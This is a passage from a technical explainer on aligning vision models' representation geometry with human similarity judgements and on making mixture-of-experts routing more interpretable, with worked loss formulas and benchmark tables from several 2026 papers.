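In the earlier toy example, dog is (10, 1), wolf is (−10, 1) and leash is (10, −1). A matrix W that sets the first entry to zero makes leash the odd one out, as most people would. But dog and wolf both become (0, 1), so no later classifier can tell them apart. A method that preserved every neighbourhood exactly would keep dog and wolf distinct, but it would also keep dog closer to leash than to wolf.

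The forerunner of this method, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), compared two linear adjustments. The "global" one matched human judgements slightly better, while the "gLocal" one, which preserves more of the relations between neighbouring images, did better on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that their later adjustment did as well as gLocal on other tasks and predicted human uncertainty better than the global version.

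They then applied the teacher to about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. They sorted the adjusted vectors into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's three probabilities served as the label for each triplet. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned several other image models, the students, to give similar probabilities. The loss for one triplet is

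Σ p log(p/q), with the sum over its three pairs

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree on all three pairs. A further penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values.

### How much closer did the students come to people?

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using ImageNet images. The table gives the range of accuracy across models, in percent. The last column shows how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

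| Images in the triplet | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| One category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The students improved most on broad comparisons between categories. A standard classifier had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it placed them near other animals. The students improved less on fine distinctions within a category, where the best model, DINOv1, scored 62.9% both before and after fine-tuning.

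On broad comparisons, the students agreed with the majority more often than individual participants did. A model that had learned only the consensus would be expected to do this, because an individual's answers include momentary lapses and personal preferences that partly cancel out in a majority vote. The result therefore doesn't mean that the students judge similarity better than people.

The students also became less certain about the triplets that people found hard. For broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and about 0.5 afterwards.

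The new geometry helped with other tasks too. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled image, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people can recognise but models tend to misclassify, it raised every model's accuracy, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Some of this improvement may come from the teacher's wider training rather than from human judgements. There is stronger evidence that human data changed the arrangement itself. When the fine-tuned model and a comparison model without the human alignment gave different answers, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more often with the fine-tuned model.

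### Whose judgements should a model learn?

A model trained on the THINGS choices learns something like an average of thousands of people's judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore context.

*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how similarity judgements differ among eight people, who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started with DreamSim, a model trained on many people's judgements. To match each person's arrangement, they learned a separate set of weights, with one weight for each of DreamSim's 1,792 features. These resemble Nosofsky's attention weights, but vary by person instead of by task.

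They then used either the general or the personal version of DreamSim to fine-tune models that predict each person's brain activity from an image. Both versions improved the match with that person's own judgements, and the personal version gave the best match overall. Only the personal version reproduced the pattern of which participants made similar judgements. Eight people are too few to show how much similarity judgements vary in general, but the result suggests that a model can move closer to the average person without capturing how individuals differ.

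### Could the same method work for language models?

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness. Training to predict the next word mainly teaches a model to distinguish between likely words, so it may do little to organise the relations between concepts that rarely compete for the same position. They did not apply their method to a language model, but they tested two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the new judgements about images. Both did about as well as the better image models had before fine-tuning, and clearly worse than the students.

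Sentence-embedding models already receive similar training, but they produce one vector for a whole sentence. A teacher for a model that generates text would need human judgements of words in context, because "bat" should be close to "owl" in one sentence and to "racket" in another. Fine-tuning would also have to preserve the directions the model needs for grammar and prediction.

### Separating experts by topic

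Developers can train mixture-of-experts models using the labels that come with training text. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a loss that encourages the model to use different experts for text from different domains.

The new loss favours this kind of split over one in which every domain uses all the experts evenly, while balancing the load over a whole batch allows either.

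It first averages the router's softmax probabilities over all the text from each domain in a batch. Let p and q be the averages for two domains, and m the midpoint between them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

D is 0 if two domains use the experts in the same proportions, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they share no experts. The loss is the average of −log D over all pairs of domains, with a tiny constant added to D to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

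The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each. One version had three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics), and another had 49 (24 English topics, 24 Chinese topics and mathematics). The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Parameters | Standard training | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
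| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The 49-label version did best at every model size, but the gains were about a point or less. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole gain came from ARC-easy, a benchmark of easy science questions, and the other six scores together fell slightly. Training was at most about 2% slower.

Li and colleagues tested whether the experts had become less interchangeable by shuffling the router's rows in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. This usually raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new loss, particularly in a few layers. Maps of expert use also differed more between domains in these models, but that is weak evidence of anything beyond successful training, because the loss rewards this difference. The shuffling test is more informative. It shows that the experts have distinct functions, but it doesn't show whether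 a person could name those functions.

The loss can work against human similarity. English and Chinese texts on the same topic have different labels, so the loss pushes their routes apart, although a bilingual reader would find a text and its translation very similar. It also pushes hardest on the domains that already use the most similar experts. The slope of −log D is −1/D, so the push on D is five times as strong at 0.1 as at 0.5. If medicine and biology naturally shared experts, the loss would push them apart more strongly than it would medicine and sport. The idea of topics came from people, but the loss doesn't use their judgements of which topics are alike.

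### Routing by angle

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tried to make the router's scores easier to inspect. They gave each expert a learned vector aᵢ, called a semantic anchor, and scored it by

gᵢ = τ cos(h, aᵢ)

where τ is a learned scale. The anchor closest in direction to the token's hidden state therefore gets the highest score.

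This is a smaller change from an ordinary router than it may seem. An ordinary logit is

pᵢ · h = ‖pᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos(h, pᵢ)

and ‖h‖ is the same for every expert. If all the router's rows had the same length, the two methods would rank the experts identically. They differ when some rows are longer. With the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the hidden state (1, 1.5), the ordinary logits are 2 and 1.5, so the first expert wins. The cosines are 0.55 and 0.83, so the second wins.

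In matched small models with 256 experts per layer, cosine routing and ordinary routing performed about equally well. Cosine routing had slightly higher perplexity with one training schedule (12.57 against 12.45) and slightly lower perplexity with another (12.52 against 12.57). The experts were also about equally specialised. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tokens that different experts received was 0.808 with cosine routing and 0.805 with ordinary routing, a difference within the variation between training runs. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe matters more for specialisation than the choice of router.

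An anchor that can be inspected may still mean nothing to a person. In one example sentence, the word "film" went mainly to an expert whose most typical tokens included "film" and "movie", but "1995" went to an expert whose most typical tokens included "Tri", "cost" and "red".

Three language models rated the coherence of nearly every expert's most typical tokens on a scale from 1 to 10. All three scored the cosine router's experts higher, by 0.12 to 0.18 points, but the differences were not statistically significant. The models classified 44–54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes, and 18–37% as specialists in meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak also used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each expert's tokens were, and these scores had almost no correlation with the language models' ratings. Both methods are automatic substitutes for human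 judgement, and human ratings would be needed to show which is better.

### Experts that write in one direction

The same researchers simplified the experts themselves in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Each expert has the form

E(h) = u · SiLU(v · h)

Here v and u are vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The expert therefore measures the hidden state along one direction, v, and can change it only along another, u. The router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and selects experts by cosine similarity.

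To label the 8,192 experts, the researchers inspected by hand the ten words that each u promotes most strongly. About 15% of the experts had a single clear theme, as in "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Another 65% mixed themes to some degree. The abstract calls the experts "monosemantic by construction", but this simplicity applies only to their geometry, since one direction can still combine several meanings, as the theory of superposition predicts.

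The clear labels predict some effects on the output. Moving the router's position towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking one geographical expert lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23% on relevant prompts. But blocking the chosen experts for numbers and linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts for the test prompts.

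An ordinary router allowed comparable steering, and the version tested had a somewhat lower perplexity than a cosine router (32.76 against 33.93). But to find the right expert in the ordinary router, the researchers had to record which experts were active, instead of reading this from the experts' positions. All these models had fewer than 100 million parameters, so the results may not hold for large ones.

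### Matching routers to experts

A router may also choose badly because its rows don't reflect what the experts can do. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, train the two to agree. Their method treats each router row, with a little random noise, as a stand-in for the tokens that its expert receives. It feeds every such row into the first matrix of every expert and records the size of the response. If Mᵢⱼ is the response of expert j to the row for expert i, the loss is

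(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [max(Mᵢⱼ − αMᵢᵢ, 0) + max(Mⱼᵢ − αMᵢᵢ, 0)], with j ≠ i

The first term penalises a row that activates another expert too strongly, and the second penalises an expert that responds too strongly to another expert's row. α lies between 0 and 1, and lower values require a larger gap.

Suppose the first expert's row produces responses of 3 in the first expert and 4 in the second, while the second expert's row produces responses of 2 and 5. With α = 1, the only violation is that the first row produces a stronger response in the second expert than in its own, and the loss is 0.25. With α = 0.5, each row must produce a response in its own expert at least twice as strong as in the other, and the loss rises to about 1.13.

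In models with 15 billion parameters, the method improved all eight benchmark scores and raised their average from 45.8 to 47.0. It added less than 1% to training time and required no extra computation when the model runs. In smaller models, every value of α from 0.4 to 1 did better than standard training, but performance fell when α was set too strictly, which suggests that some overlap between experts is useful.

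Lv and colleagues show that the weights of different experts form clearer clusters after this training. This is evidence that the experts specialise, but not that people can readily interpret their specialities. The loss rewards agreement between the router and the experts and doesn't use human judgements. An expert that handled both bruises and diodes could therefore satisfy it perfectly if its router row responded to the same mixture.

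### Should a model share our geometry?

The best argument for making a model's geometry more human is that it can make the model more reliable. People group a lizard with other animals even against an unusual background, and a model that groups lizards by texture is more likely to fail when the texture changes. The gains on ImageNet-A fit this explanation. A more human geometry could also make explanations easier to follow. If a system justifies a decision by showing the most similar past cases, people can check the decision more easily when they recognise why those cases are similar.

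But a model sometimes needs distinctions that people don't make. Most people would judge an edible mushroom and its poisonous double to be almost identical, and a classifier that learned to do the same would be dangerous. In Python, two lines that differ only by a few spaces of indentation can belong to different parts of a program, although a casual reader would hardly notice the difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that perfect alignment with people may not always be desirable, partly because human judgements contain errors and contradictions. Fine-tuning brought no improvement in eight of their 40 tests with a single labelled image per category.

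These goals conflict less if training changes the broad arrangement and preserves local differences, as the penalties in their method are meant to ensure. Training can then move animals closer together while keeping the two mushrooms apart. How closely the geometry can match human judgement this way probably depends on the task, since a tool for sorting holiday photographs needs fewer unusual distinctions than one for identifying fungi.

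One could also leave the model unchanged and apply an adjustment such as x′ = W x + b only when showing people which cases are similar. The model would lose no accuracy, but it would still use x to make its decisions, so the cases that look most similar to a person might not be the ones it treats most alike.
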